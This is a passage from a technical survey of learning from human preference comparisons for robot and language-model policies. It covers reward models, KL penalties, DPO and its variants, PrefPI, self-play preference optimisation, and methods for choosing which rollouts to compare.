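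Christiano and colleagues showed people short clips instead of whole episodes to save human time. They estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work with whole trajectories, for less than ten times the human effort. The program learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame of video. Very short clips were inefficient because people needed a moment to understand what they were seeing.

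### Why the reward model needs new comparisons

In one variant of the experiment, a scripted teacher gave all its answers at the start of training instead of throughout. The learner performed poorly, and some of its behaviour was bizarre. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves.

The early comparisons covered only the behaviour of an untrained policy. In Pong, such a policy mostly misses the ball, so the comparisons show that missing is bad but little about how to win a rally. Similarly, if a cup-carrying arm dropped almost every cup, the reward model would learn from the teacher's answers to penalise drops, and a policy that grips the cup and never moves would score well. When the teacher sees that policy's rollouts, a few comparisons with runs that make some progress can correct the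 error.

Christiano and colleagues therefore asked people for comparisons throughout training, more often early on. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed the untrained policy. The rate of comparisons then halved after two million time steps and would fall to a tenth of its initial value after 18 million. In the Atari games, they trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that older behaviour wouldn't dominate.

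How often the reward model needs updating probably depends on how far the policy moves. In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) never updated theirs after fitting it. They trained a humanoid robot to pack a box, insert a bottle into a carrier and pass a plate between its hands. People compared 100 pairs of whole rollouts. A vision-language model proposed several sets of step rewards for each rollout, and the program kept the sets whose totals agreed best with the human answers and trained the reward model on them.

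The robot performed 100 rollouts per task in each of two rounds. The program marked each short sequence of actions as good if it scored in the top 30% among sequences that began in similar-looking situations. It then retrained the policy with the marks as an extra input, much as RECAP does. Success rates rose to nearly 100%.

This contradicts the Pong result less than it seems to. The humanoid's policy started with two hours of demonstrations per task, and people's comparisons included some of those demonstrations. The reward model had therefore learned from good behaviour before the first round, whereas the Pong learner started from random play and had to improve much more.

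### Staying close to the starting policy

A policy cloned from demonstrations already performs the task, so it is worth preserving, unlike a random initial policy. The teacher's comparisons may concern only one small aspect of the task, and training on them alone can destroy the other abilities the policy learned from the demonstrations. The reward model is also least reliable for behaviour unlike anything the teacher has compared, so a policy that moves far from the cloned one may exploit the reward model's errors.

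The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for departing from the starting policy, π₀:

J_β(π) = E[Û(τ)] − β × KL(π, π₀)

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares the probabilities the two policies give to the same actions. At each step, it is the average of ln π(a|s) − ln π₀(a|s) over the actions the new policy π takes. β sets the weight of the penalty.

The penalty is much larger when the new policy adopts an action that the starting policy almost never took. If π₀ starts gently half the time and the new policy does so 80% of the time, the divergence for that step is 0.19. If π₀ starts abruptly 1% of the time and the new policy does so half the time, it is 1.61. PPO's separate limit restricts each update only relative to the previous policy, so many small updates could still take the policy far from π₀.

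*FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a *diffusion policy*, which generates a short sequence of actions by removing random noise in stages. The probability of the final sequence has no simple formula, so the policy gradient is hard to compute. FDPP therefore treats each of 50 noise-removal stages as a separate decision. Each stage has a known probability formula, and all the stages share the credit for the resulting sequence.

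All the experiments took place in simulation. For each preference, a person labelled 1,024 pairs of single states, not rollouts, and the program fitted a reward model once. PPO with a KL penalty then trained the cloned policy further. The table shows how the new preferences affected success at the original tasks:

| Original task | Added preference | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
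| Pushing a T-shaped block to a target | Keep the pusher out of one corner | 98% | 90% |
| Stacking two blocks | Centre the top block | 88% | 92% |
| Stacking two blocks | Align the blocks' edges | 88% | 96% |

The stacking preferences helped because a centred or aligned block is less likely to fall. The average final distance between the blocks' centres shrank from 3.9 to 0.9 centimetres, and the average misalignment from 33 to 21 degrees. In the pushing task, the preference conflicted with the quickest route, and the average episode grew from 58 to 120 steps.

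When the KL weight was too small, performance on the pushing task collapsed. That task's reward model scored only the pusher's position, not the block's movement, so the learner could get information about the original task only from the starting policy. When the weight was too large, the policy hardly changed. The weight's effect was less regular in the stacking tasks, so researchers may have to tune it for each preference. All three preferences were simple enough to write as formulas, so the experiments show that the training method works but don't test it on preferences that people find hard to specify.

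Language-model training uses the same loop, with a whole response as the rollout. The model answers a prompt, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a policy gradient method makes high-scoring answers more likely. One version samples several answers to the same prompt and sets each answer's baseline to the average score of the others. A KL penalty usually keeps the model close to its starting point. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an influential early example, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Lambert says this loop is now only one part of the training that follows a language model's initial training on text. Developers also train models on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, often without the KL penalty.

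### Comparing whole rollouts on several qualities

Policy gradient methods need many new rollouts, which are quick to collect in a simulator but slow on a real robot. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the policy gradient with a form of supervised learning and also changes the question that people answer.

In *Freeform Preference Learning* (FPL), annotators watch two whole rollouts side by side and compare them on separate qualities, such as speed, hygiene and neatness. In one task, a robot arm moves a slice of toast from a tray to a plate. One rollout may pick up the toast with the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast, so it is hard to say which is better overall. Annotators named the qualities for this task themselves in ordinary language, but chose from a preset list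 in the other three real-robot tasks.

One reward model handles all the qualities. It is a pretrained vision-language model that receives images from the rollout together with the name of a quality, l, and produces a score, Û(τ, l). Training minimises this loss:

loss = −Σ ln [1 / (1 + exp(−(Û(τ⁺, l) − Û(τ⁻, l))))]

The sum runs over every judgment except ties, which the program drops. τ⁺ is the rollout the annotator preferred on quality l, and τ⁻ is the other rollout. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the quality as an extra input, so the same rollout can be τ⁺ for speed and τ⁻ for hygiene. Because the qualities are words, judgments labelled "fast" can also help the model score "speed".

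To train the policy, the researchers select a set of K representative qualities and score every rollout and demonstration on each. They standardise the scores so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation better. The policy then learns to repeat the recorded actions, with the scores as an additional input. Training maximises the sum of

ln π(aₜ | sₜ, l₁, z₁, …, l_K, z_K)

over all recorded steps, where z₁ to z_K are the standardised scores of the rollout that the step came from. Bad rollouts stay in the training data, labelled with low scores. In use, an operator requests high scores, and the policy produces the kind of actions that came with high scores in the data. The robot then performs new rollouts, annotators compare them, and the program retrains both models.

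Torne and colleagues tested each method with 20 rollouts per real-robot task. Filtered cloning copies the demonstrations and the learner's own successful rollouts. The "overall preference" method trains its policy the same way as FPL, but people judge only which run is better overall. Because FPL collects multiple judgments per pair, the researchers collected enough overall judgments to roughly match its total, except in the shorts task, where that would have taken too many resources.

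| Task | Cloning | Filtered cloning | Overall preference | FPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 68% | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Plating toast | 15% | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 10% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 33% | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 31% | 37% | 34% | 75% |

FPL's average is 38 percentage points above the next best method. Some of this lead comes from the bowl task, which tested whether an operator could direct the robot to one of three bowls. FPL had a score for each bowl, while the other methods gave the operator no way to choose and placed the cube almost at random. Without that task, FPL still averages 73%, compared with 40% for filtered cloning.

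The toast task gives the clearest evidence for judging qualities separately. Annotators compared 295 pairs of rollouts and made over 1,477 judgments, about five per pair, using 41 labels. Many labels were synonyms, and the final policy used five qualities and succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts. The policy trained on 1,492 overall judgments succeeded in only two, so the number of judgments can't explain the difference.

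In simulation, the advantage was sometimes much smaller. One task required the robot to put two objects into the correct boxes in the right order without dropping them. FPL succeeded 84% of the time and the overall-preference method 79%, a difference well within the margin of error for three training runs. A third method, which used FPL's reward model but trained the policy by giving more weight to high-scoring rollouts, succeeded only 18% of the time. On this task, how the policy was trained mattered far more than the number of qualities.

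Separate scores can also let a policy combine behaviours that never occurred together in the demonstrations. In another simulated task, the robot had to place a nut on the right-hand peg quickly. The demonstrations included fast placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. When the researchers requested high scores for both speed and the right peg, FPL's policy placed the nut faster than any right-peg demonstration. It took about a third less time than the overall-preference policy.

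FPL was about 1.85 times as fast per judgment as a single overall comparison, because annotators watch each pair of videos once and then answer several questions. But at five judgments per pair, each pair would take about 2.7 times as long. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much the additional answers improve the policy, and that differed greatly between the toast and the simulated boxes.

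The questions can also change as the learner improves, so new rollouts help refine the criteria as well as the scores. In the shorts task, early judgments were mostly about whether each fold happened at all, and later ones were about wrinkles and the final alignment.

FPL doesn't fit a single utility, however, so it doesn't determine how much speed is worth giving up for better hygiene. Annotators no longer have to make that trade-off when they compare two runs, but someone must make it when choosing which scores to request from the robot. Requesting the highest score on every quality doesn't solve this if no rollout in the data comes close to that combination. Torne and colleagues leave the automatic choice of scores to future work.

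## Can rankings change the policy without a fitted objective?

A program can skip the reward model and use the teacher's rankings to adjust the policy directly. The learner then has no reward model whose mistakes it could exploit, but the program can't score new rollouts without the teacher either. Researchers have tried four main approaches:

- copying the best rollouts
- amplifying the difference between the best rollouts and the rest
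- making each preferred rollout more likely relative to a rejected one
- changing the policy in whatever direction wins comparisons

### Copying the winners

In the simplest method, the learner performs N rollouts, the teacher selects the best m, and the learner trains its policy on those m by behaviour cloning. The new policy then performs the next batch, and the process repeats.

This method assumes that the actions in good rollouts are good on average. A highly ranked rollout of the cup task may still contain a clumsy grasp, which the policy copies along with the rest. A more serious limit is that the selected rollouts only show behavior the policy already produces.

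Suppose the teacher wants the arm to lift the cup higher, and the height follows a bell curve across runs. Keeping the top 40% of runs raises the average by 0.97 standard deviations but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.56 of its previous value. If each round fits a new bell curve to the runs kept, the second round adds 0.54 of the original standard deviation and the third adds 0.30. The total gain stays below 2.2 of the original standard deviations, however many rounds follow. In practice, imperfect copying may restore some of the lost variation.

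*PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested iterated cloning on three simulated tasks in which the preferred behaviour was very rare at the start, and cloning hardly changed the policy. On three other tasks, the policy already succeeded about half the time, and the rankings simply put successes above failures. On these, cloning and the paper's own method did best overall, with cloning slightly ahead on two tasks. Cloning the winners is therefore a reasonable choice when the desired behaviour is already common.

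### Amplifying what distinguishes the winners

PrefPI (preference-guided policy iteration) also starts from the selected rollouts, but contrasts them with the policy's wider behaviour. It works with diffusion policies and closely related models. Each round has five steps:

1. The policy performs N rollouts, and the teacher selects the best m without ordering them.
2. The program puts these in a preferred set. It also adds all the successful rollouts to a general set that grows from round to round.
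3. One network trains on both sets. In the preferred examples, the task instruction starts with an extra marker, so the network learns to make two predictions: a general one, v₀, and a preferred one, v₁.
4. At each noise-removal step, the program combines the two predictions as v = v₀ + w(v₁ − v₀), where w is the strength of the guidance.
5. The resulting policy performs the next batch.

This way of combining predictions is called *classifier-free guidance*. With w = 0 the policy behaves as in the general set, and with w = 1 it imitates the winners. With a larger w, it goes further in the same direction. As a rough illustration, if the general prediction lifts the cup 10 centimetres and the preferred one 11, the policy aims for 15 when w = 5. Rho and colleagues used a w of 5 with their largest model.

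To analyse the method, they calculated how likely the teacher is to select a rollout of utility u. Let F(u) be the share of the policy's rollouts with a utility of at most u. Each of the other N − 1 rollouts is better with probability 1 − F(u), and the teacher selects the rollout if no more than m − 1 of them are better:

g(u) = Σⱼ C(N−1, j) × [1 − F(u)]ʲ × F(u)^(N−1−j), for j from 0 to m − 1

C(N−1, j) is the number of ways to choose j rollouts from N − 1. If the teacher selects the top 4 of 10 rollouts, a median rollout is selected when at most three of the nine others rank above it, which has probability (1 + 9 + 36 + 84)/512, or 25%. A rollout at the 90th percentile is selected 99% of the time.

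The winners therefore follow the policy's own distribution of rollouts, p(τ), reweighted by g(U(τ)). In the idealised case, guidance raises this weight to the power w:

p_w(τ) ∝ p(τ) × g(U(τ))^w

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". For the top 4 of 10, the weights relative to a median rollout are:

| Percentile of the rollout | Chance of selection | Weight with w = 1 | Weight with w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
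| 50th | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| 75th | 83% | 3.3 | 380 |
| 90th | 99% | 3.9 | 910 |
| 99th | Almost 100% | 3.9 | 950 |

Strong guidance almost eliminates mediocre rollouts but barely separates good ones from excellent ones, because the teacher selects both nearly every time. New rankings separate them again, since a rollout that was excellent in one round may be only average in the next.

Rho and colleagues proved that stronger guidance can't lower the expected utility in this idealised case. When w increases slightly, a rollout becomes more likely if its ln g is above the average under p_w and less likely if it is below. The expected utility therefore changes at the rate

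dE[U]/dw = Cov(U, ln g(U))

where Cov is the covariance under p_w. To see why it can't be negative, draw two rollouts at random. The one with higher utility has at least as high a value of ln g, so multiplying the difference in utility by the difference in ln g never gives a negative number. The average of this product is twice the covariance. Because w = 0 gives the current policy, any positive w gives an expected utility at least as high.

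The proof requires only that a better rollout is never less likely to be selected than a worse one, so it also covers a teacher who makes some random mistakes. However, reweighting can't produce a rollout whose probability is zero. Whether PrefPI can reach new behaviour depends on how well the network extrapolates, which the proof doesn't address. The working program also differs from the ideal version because it uses past successes as its general set and guides short sequences of actions instead of whole rollouts.

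### PrefPI in practice

The real-robot test used π0.5, an earlier model in the same series as π∗0.6. A robot arm had to pick up a cube and put it on a plate, which it could do only after training on 100 demonstrations. The preference was for lifting the cube higher. Three rounds of 50 ranked rollouts raised the maximum height from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres, and three more rounds raised it only to 20.4. In separate tests, 150 rollouts cut the task time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds, and a preference for throwing the cube further increased the distance about 4.5-fold. The success rate stayed above 90% in most rounds.

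The researchers didn't test cloning on the real robot, where the initial heights had a standard deviation of 27% of their mean. If those heights followed a bell curve, the calculation above would give about 16 centimetres after three rounds of cloning, and at most about 17 after any number of rounds. PrefPI exceeded 17 centimetres, but cloning alone might have achieved more than half of the rise in height.

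In the simulated tests, the rankings came from scores such as a bowl's maximum height, not from people. Rho and colleagues don't say who ranked the real-robot rollouts, but they report using the same speed and height preferences as in simulation and describe no human participants, so measurements may have determined these rankings too. In any case, height, time and distance are easier to rank consistently than most things people care about.

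The comparison with other methods was run in simulation, with the same number of ranked rollouts for each. PrefPI produced the largest change on two of the three tasks with rare behaviour: dropping a can further to one side and finishing faster. On the third, reaching for a block by a wider path, FDPP took a wider path and succeeded more often. FDPP fits a reward model first and performed about twice as many rollouts in total as PrefPI, but it didn't make the robot meaningfully faster on the speed task.

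Strong steering can damage the original skill. PrefPI's success rate on the wider-path task fell to roughly 30%. In other simulated tasks with π0.5, the success rate mostly stayed above 90% during the early rounds, which produced about half of the total change. Steering further reduced it by 20–30%.

The wider-path policy had very little initial variety. Over 250 rollouts, its detours averaged 1.90 centimetres with a standard deviation of 0.022. To test whether this mattered, the researchers trained two policies on 100 artificial demonstrations each, both centred on a lifting height of 15 centimetres. After training on heights between 12.5 and 17.5 centimetres, PrefPI reached about 24 centimetres with more than 85% success. After training on heights between 14 and 16 centimetres, it reached only about 20 centimetres with roughly 50% success. A policy trained on more varied demonstrations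 therefore seems easier to steer safely.

### Raising one rollout's probability relative to another's

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which researchers introduced for language models in 2023, learns from pairs. It starts from the objective with a KL penalty for departing from the starting policy π₀. If the program could set the probability of every rollout freely, the best choice would be proportional to π₀(τ) × exp(U(τ)/β). Solving this for the utility gives

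U(τ) = β × ln [π(τ)/π₀(τ)] + constant

The policy itself therefore implies a utility for each rollout, up to a constant. Inserting these utilities into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss for the policy:

loss = −Σ ln [1 / (1 + exp(−D))], with D = β × (ln [π(τ⁺)/π₀(τ⁺)] − ln [π(τ⁻)/π₀(τ⁻)])

As before, τ⁺ is the preferred rollout and τ⁻ the rejected one. The environment's transition probabilities cancel, so each logarithm is a sum over the rollout's steps, and small changes add up. If training makes each of the 200 actions in τ⁺ 1% more likely and each of the 200 in τ⁻ 1% less likely, D is 0.4 when β is 0.1. The predicted probability that τ⁺ is preferred then rises from 50% to 60%.

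*Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) points out that the derivation holds only if each action always leads to the same next state. In reality, chance also affects what happens after a policy acts. In the earlier example with doubled utilities, the cautious policy always earns 10, while the fast one earns 12 or 0 and wins 53% of comparisons. If π₀ chooses each option half the time and β is 1, the loss is lowest when the new policy goes fast in 53% of episodes. Maximizing average utility with the same penalty would make it go fast in only 6%, but with random outcomes the loss tracks the win rate instead.

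*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied this loss to whole robot rollouts under the name *trajectory-wise preference optimisation*. Each round, it ranks a batch of new rollouts and pairs each of the top m with each of the bottom m, so the five best and five worst give 25 pairs. After training on these pairs, the policy generates the next batch of rollouts.

A computed score, rather than a person, ranked these rollouts. The score combined a success mark, the policy's own probability of producing the rollout, and costs from functions that a language model wrote for each stage of a task. In 300 real-world trials covering 30 tasks, the trained policy succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 39% for a version of DPO with preferences for individual steps and 32% for the cloned starting policy.

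The ranking contributed more than the success marks alone. In simulation, the full ranking led to 43% success, compared with 35% for random pairs of one success and one failure. When the researchers adjusted the costs to emphasise safety, the collision rate on the real robot fell from 53% to 30%. The method can follow different objectives, but if an objective can't be written as a cost, a person would have to supply the rankings.

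Another weakness of the loss is that it depends only on the difference D. If the log-probability of the preferred rollout falls by 10 and that of the rejected rollout falls by 30, D rises and the loss improves, even though the preferred rollout is now about 22,000 times less likely. Rho and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in their DPO baseline, where training could improve the loss by making the network worse at reproducing rejected rollouts. They limited how much this could improve the loss to keep training stable.

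### Judging decisions instead of rewards

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL; Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) assumes that people compare runs by how close each decision was to the best one available, rather than by the reward each run earned. It makes this assumption because a teacher may rank one failed run above another when the cup got closer to the table, which a reward given only on arrival can't explain.

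Under a standard objective that also rewards some randomness, the advantage of an action equals α × ln π*(a|s), where π* is the best policy and α sets the weight of the randomness. The policy can therefore stand in for the advantages. CPL uses the same form of loss as DPO, with

D = α × (Σ γᵗ ln π(aₜ⁺|sₜ⁺) − Σ γᵗ ln π(aₜ⁻|sₜ⁻))

The factor γ, usually just below 1, gives later steps slightly less weight. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same expression for whole trajectories without this factor.

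Hejna and colleagues proved that CPL finds the best policy if it has unlimited comparisons and people judge as assumed. This holds even when outcomes are partly random, because an advantage already averages over luck. But the teacher also has to ignore luck when comparing runs. If someone bumps the table and the teacher marks the run down for the spill, CPL treats the arm's actions as mistakes even though they didn't cause it.

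With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, and some favour actions that appear in no rollout. The researchers therefore multiply the loser's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1. Raising the probability of both rollouts by the same amount then lowers the loss, which keeps the policy closer to the recorded behaviour.

The main tests of CPL used 64-step clips from six simulated manipulation tasks, with preferences supplied by a well-trained program. CPL beat the alternatives on five of the six tasks when each clip appeared in only one comparison. When the policy worked from camera images, CPL did about as well as a method that fits a reward model, and it trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5. However, long clips need a lot of graphics memory, which is a drawback for whole episodes.

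A smaller test used 100 or 500 real human preferences per dataset. CPL outscored an earlier method with a fitted reward on one hopping dataset, 109 to 87, but scored lower on one walking dataset, 48 to 77. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who labelled the walking clips followed fixed rules that didn't match CPL's assumption. With so few preferences, they also had to fit a model of the person's choices and use it to label more pairs, so this test doesn't show that CPL works without a fitted model of preferences.

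### Is every step of the winner better?

Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, adapted DPO to diffusion policies by adding up the log-ratios over the noise-removal stages of each action. For rankings of whole rollouts, they assume that each action in the winner is likely to be better than the action at the same step of the loser. Their basic loss makes a separate comparison at every step:

loss = −Σₜ ln [1 / (1 + exp(−Dₜ))]

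Dₜ is the difference in log-ratios at step t alone, so using it to compare runs assumes that the preferred run has the better action at every step. This can easily be false. In run A, the arm tilts the cup at step 40, levels it at step 60 and delivers it full. In run B, it moves smoothly until step 180 and then drops the cup. The teacher prefers A, so training pushes the policy to make the tilt at step 40 more likely and B's smooth movement less likely. Only the comparisons around step 180 push the policy in the right direction.

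The paired steps may not even involve similar situations. If run A is faster, its arm may be lowering the cup onto the table at step 100 while run B's arm is still moving toward the table, and each action may be right for its own state.

GRAPE's loss also raises the probability of the tilt, because it increases the probability of all the winner's actions. But training can bring the loss down by making the drop very unlikely, without ranking the tilt above B's smooth movement. With many varied pairs, the misleading comparisons partly cancel out in either method, as long as tilts are more common in losing runs.

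The tests in RoDiF were unlikely to reveal this problem. They used simulated tasks with a clear choice between types of behaviour, such as passing obstacles on the left or the right, or sorting the red block before the blue one. The researchers chose one type as the winner and paired every winning rollout with every losing one. In the obstacle task, 20 of each gave 400 pairs, and the share of left-hand paths rose from 20% to 88%. In the sorting task, the share of rollouts with the preferred order rose only from 23% to 38%.

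RoDiF also has a loss that tolerates wrong labels. It counts the step comparisons that agree with the policy and requires only a share of about 1 − γ, where γ is now the expected share of errors. When the researchers reversed 30% of the labels in the obstacle task, the share of left-hand paths still reached 84%. In principle, this tolerance could also help with misleading steps like the tilt, but the researchers didn't test that.

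### Language-model agents

A language-model agent works through a task in several turns, such as searching for information, running a program and writing an answer. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) applies the DPO loss to whole attempts at a question, preferring those with better reasoning or a correct final answer. According to the paper, this gives only coarse supervision. If an attempt contains nine useful searches and one wrong calculation, training makes the searches less likely along with the calculation.

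Length is also a problem because each extra turn lowers the probability of the complete attempt. If every turn has a probability of 0.5, the attempt's log-probability is −6.9 for ten turns and −13.9 for twenty. A loss that compares these raw sums without a reference policy scores the longer attempt lower before training begins. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) describes an earlier method, DMPO, that corrects for length, and another, ETO, that contrasts complete successes with complete failures.

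*Agentic-DPO* compares single actions taken in the same state, where the preferred action is the expert's and the rejected one is what the current model would do. This avoids RoDiF's problem of comparing actions from different situations, but it requires a demonstration, which a person who can only rank finished attempts couldn't supply.

People may also prefer shorter attempts. *DEPO* (2025) gives desirable attempts a bonus for using fewer turns and less text per turn. It learns from stored data without needing paired attempts.

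### Testing small changes to the policy

Another method treats the policy's parameters like a set of dials: turn them slightly in a random direction and ask whether the behaviour improved. Zhang and Ying's *zeroth-order policy gradient* does this as follows:

1. The program draws a random direction, v, and creates a second policy by moving all d parameters a distance μ in that direction.
2. Both policies perform N rollouts, which the program pairs up.
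3. For each pair, M people say which rollout they prefer. The share who choose the changed policy's rollout is p.
4. The program converts each share into a difference in utility, ln [p/(1 − p)], and averages these differences over the pairs.
5. It multiplies the average by d/μ and moves the original parameters along v in proportion to the result. If the changed policy did worse, the parameters move the opposite way.

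If 731 of 1,000 people prefer the changed policy's rollout, the estimated difference in utility is 1, the log-odds of 0.731. The method fits no function, but it assumes a known formula, such as Bradley–Terry, that links utility to choices. It needs several people to compare each pair because a single answer makes the share 0 or 1, where the log-odds are infinite. The program therefore keeps the share away from 0 and 1.

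Because step 4 converts each comparison into utility before averaging, this method can estimate average utility even when outcomes are random. In the example with the cautious and fast policies, the differences are +2 in 60% of pairs and −10 in the rest, so the average is correctly −2.8. In practice, large losses are the hardest to estimate. When the difference is 10, fewer than one person in 20,000 would choose the worse run, so comparisons from 1,000 people could hardly measure it.

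The theoretical guarantee is weak for large policies. It covers only convergence to a *stationary point*, where no small change helps much, and a far better policy may exist elsewhere. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound on the number of human answers grows as d⁸H³/ε⁵, where d is the number of parameters and ε is the squared slope allowed at the end. Doubling d multiplies this bound by at least 256. The number of answers needed in practice may be much lower, but robot policies can have billions of parameters.

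Zhang and Ying tested the method on a five-by-five grid with 100 policy parameters and episodes of 20 steps. Each move had a 40% chance of going the opposite way. For every update, 1,000 simulated judges each compared 1,000 pairs, giving a million answers. The final policy earned an average of 1.94 points, compared with 1.80 for PPO with a reward model and 1.71 for a version of DPO that kept collecting new comparisons. Ordinary DPO earned −4.13, partly because it had to stay close to a poor starting policy.

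In a variant with a different formula for human choices, reducing the panel from 1,000 judges to 100 hardly changed the final result but made training less steady. Even with 100 judges, each update required 100,000 answers. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that the number of questions may limit practical use, and suggest replacing human answers with AI feedback.

### When preferences run in circles

No utility function can represent cyclic preferences, which arise easily in groups. If one teacher ranks three behaviours A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model has to score one behaviour highest or score all three equally.

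*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses wins as the reward instead of fitting an objective. Its method, *self-play preference optimisation*, compares the learner's latest rollout with a queue of 10 to 100 of its recent rollouts. Each win counts as 1 and each loss as −1. The program averages the results, divides the average equally among the steps of the rollout, and passes these step rewards to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

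The goal is a *minimax winner*, the kind of unbeaten mixture that Busa-Fekete and colleagues studied. For the three teachers, it chooses A, B and C each a third of the time. Finding such a mixture would normally mean training two competing policies. Swamy and colleagues proved that one policy is enough, because two policies that start identical and follow the same update rule stay identical.

The guarantee applies to the average of all the policies from training, not the last one. In one simulation, a four-legged robot's rollout lost to any other rollout that ended slightly further around a circle. The robot's final position kept moving around the circle as training continued, so anyone who used only the final policy would get one point on the circle instead of the mixture.

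Scripts supplied all the preferences. In a test where a group's preferences among three options were circular, self-play found almost exactly the right mixture, while a reward model settled on a single option. When the preferences followed a true reward, self-play learned at least as efficiently overall as the reward-model method. When answers were randomly reversed, self-play did noticeably worse on some tasks, because a direct win count doesn't average out mistakes the way a fitted model does.

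In the earlier example with cautious, fast and uneven policies, a single teacher's preferences were circular. The minimax winner chooses the cautious policy 41% of the time and each of the others 29% of the time. Its average utility is 4.65, compared with 5.2 for the uneven policy alone. Self-play is therefore better suited to reconciling different people's preferences than to maximising one person's average utility.

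The method also needs 10 to 100 comparisons for each new rollout, far more than a person could make. *ArenaRL* (2026) addresses a similar problem for language-model agents. It ranks a group of attempts at the same task and turns the ranking into a training signal. A full round-robin compares every pair of attempts and scores each attempt by its share of wins, which takes 28 comparisons for eight attempts and 496 for 32. *ArenaRL* therefore uses the round-robin mainly as a standard for judging tournament formats that need fewer comparisons.

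## Which rollouts should the person compare?

A teacher can compare only so many pairs of rollouts, and choosing the pairs at random wastes many of those comparisons. Some pairs look nearly identical, so the teacher's choice is close to a coin toss. In others, one rollout is so clearly better that the program could have predicted the teacher's choice.

Suppose a program must estimate how many extra seconds a teacher would accept to avoid spilling one drop, given only that the number is between 0 and 10. In each question, the teacher chooses between a run that spills nothing and one that is x seconds faster but spills a drop. Ten error-free answers narrow the range to 1.7 seconds on average if x is random, but to a hundredth of a second if x is always the midpoint of the remaining range.

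No real teacher could answer the last few of those questions, because the two runs would seem equally good. In a similar example from Bıyık and colleagues, a program that halves the range of possible speeds may leave the teacher to choose whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A question is useful only if its answer is hard for the program to predict and the teacher can give it easily.

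### Information gain

*Information gain* measures this in bits. It is the program's uncertainty about the answer minus the part that comes from the teacher's own indecision:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

Here w stands for the teacher's unknown utility weights, and the average runs over the weights the program has not ruled out. H is the entropy. For two possible answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certain answer.

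Suppose only two hypotheses about the teacher remain, and they are equally likely:

- If both give the first rollout a 90% chance of being preferred, the answer has an entropy of 0.47 bits. All of it comes from the teacher's indecision, so the gain is 0.47 − 0.47 = 0.
- If both predict a coin toss, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0.
- If one hypothesis gives the first rollout 90% and the other gives it 10%, the program cannot predict the answer at all, but the teacher is fairly sure of it. The gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

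Once the person answers the last question, the hypothesis that predicted their answer has a probability of 90%, so another question of the same kind would yield only 0.21 bits.

Real programs draw a large sample of possible weights from the posterior instead of using only two. They calculate the gain for each candidate pair and show the teacher the pair with the highest gain. Wilson and colleagues' expected belief change, from 2012, was an earlier, related rule.

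### Comparing a new rollout with the best so far

Other early work looked for good behaviour more than for information. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had the learner perform one new rollout at a time, which the expert compared with the best one so far, τ*. Their program looks for the policy whose rollouts have the highest *expected utility of selection*:

EUS(τ) = E[max(Û(τ), Û(τ*))]

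The average covers all utility functions that agree with the rankings so far. Because the expert keeps the better rollout, a risky candidate can be worth showing. If the best rollout so far has a utility of 5, a candidate equally likely to have a utility of 8 or 0 scores (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5. A candidate certain to have a utility of 5.5 scores only 5.5.

In a simulated cancer treatment and in Mountain Car, the method needed about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning, which had started from an expert's demonstration. A program emulated the expert in both tasks. The researchers compared their selection rule with random choice only on an artificial problem, where the rule's advantage disappeared as the number of features rose from 10 to 100.

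*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) added an explicit model of the user's mistakes, which *APRIL* lacked. In this model, the user never makes a mistake when the difference in utility between the two rollouts, z, is larger than a threshold δ. For smaller differences, the user prefers the better rollout with probability (δ + z)/(2δ). For example, if δ is 2 and z is 1, the user is right 75% of the time. Because δ is unknown, the program averages over all values up to a limit, M. It does this separately for each answer, so that one bad mistake can't rule out the right utility function.

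The researchers varied how often a simulated user made mistakes and how unreliable the program assumed the user to be. On a grid with 25 states, the user made more mistakes when the program underestimated the user's reliability. The program then gave the answers less weight and learned more slowly, so it kept showing poor rollouts that were hard to tell apart.

The learner needed about 30 comparisons on the grid, 15 to ride a simulated bicycle and two to balance a pole on a cart. The researchers also taught Nao, a humanoid robot, to reach a target pose such as a raised hand. This took 10 comparisons when the robot had 13 possible states and 24 comparisons when it had 20 states. The researchers don't say whether a person or a program compared the robot's attempts.

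### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, aimed to learn the utility weights themselves. Their program updates a distribution over the weights after each answer, much as Wilson and colleagues' program did over policies. Before rescaling, each update shrinks the distribution's total, because weights that predicted a different answer lose much of their probability. *Volume removal* picks the pair of rollouts that guarantees the largest reduction, whichever one the teacher prefers:

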